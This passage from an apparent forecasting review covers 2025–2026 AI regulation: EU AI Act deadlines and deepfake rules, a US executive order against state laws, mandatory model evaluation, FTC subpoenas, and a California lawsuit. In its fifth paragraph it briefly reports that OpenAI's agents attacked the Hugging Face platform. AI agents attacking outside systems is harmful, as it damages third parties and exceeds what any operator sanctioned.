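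Lawmakers did not delay all of the Act's rules. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the Omnibus also extended the Act's restrictions to sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child abuse. Because lawmakers delayed the broad rules but also responded to a specific new harm, it is unclear how a forecast about whether governments will "keep up" should count both.

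In the United States, the federal government first tried to limit regulation. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order can't abolish a state law by itself. State of AI had predicted such an order and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional, and counts the prediction about the Court as still open. An expert writing for Just Security, a law and policy journal, considered the order legally vulnerable and expected states to keep regulating while the federal government did not.

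That forecast was too pessimistic about Washington, at least outside Congress. By May 2026, the administration was moving towards mandatory evaluation of the most advanced models (Jordamøn, 2026, *LLMs on Lockdown*). In June it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Mondaq's *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* was more accurate, predicting a year of executive action, assertive agencies and state experiments, with no agreement on who should be in charge.

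Ojanen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the lack of severe restrictions on large models had borne out their panel's answers. That still holds for AI in general, because companies have continued to release larger models, but the June order means it no longer holds for every model and every user. LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict an initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint would make state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release. The order came sooner than the first argument would suggest, but it applied to models already on the market, which is consistent with the second.

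The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It sought documents on topics including safety incidents and safeguards. The agency is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Congress gave it that power in 1938. California went further in November and sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

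The FTC's inquiry is good evidence that a government can act on new technology without waiting for a new law. It is weaker evidence that existing law will steer AI, because an agency can investigate for years without changing anything. Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.
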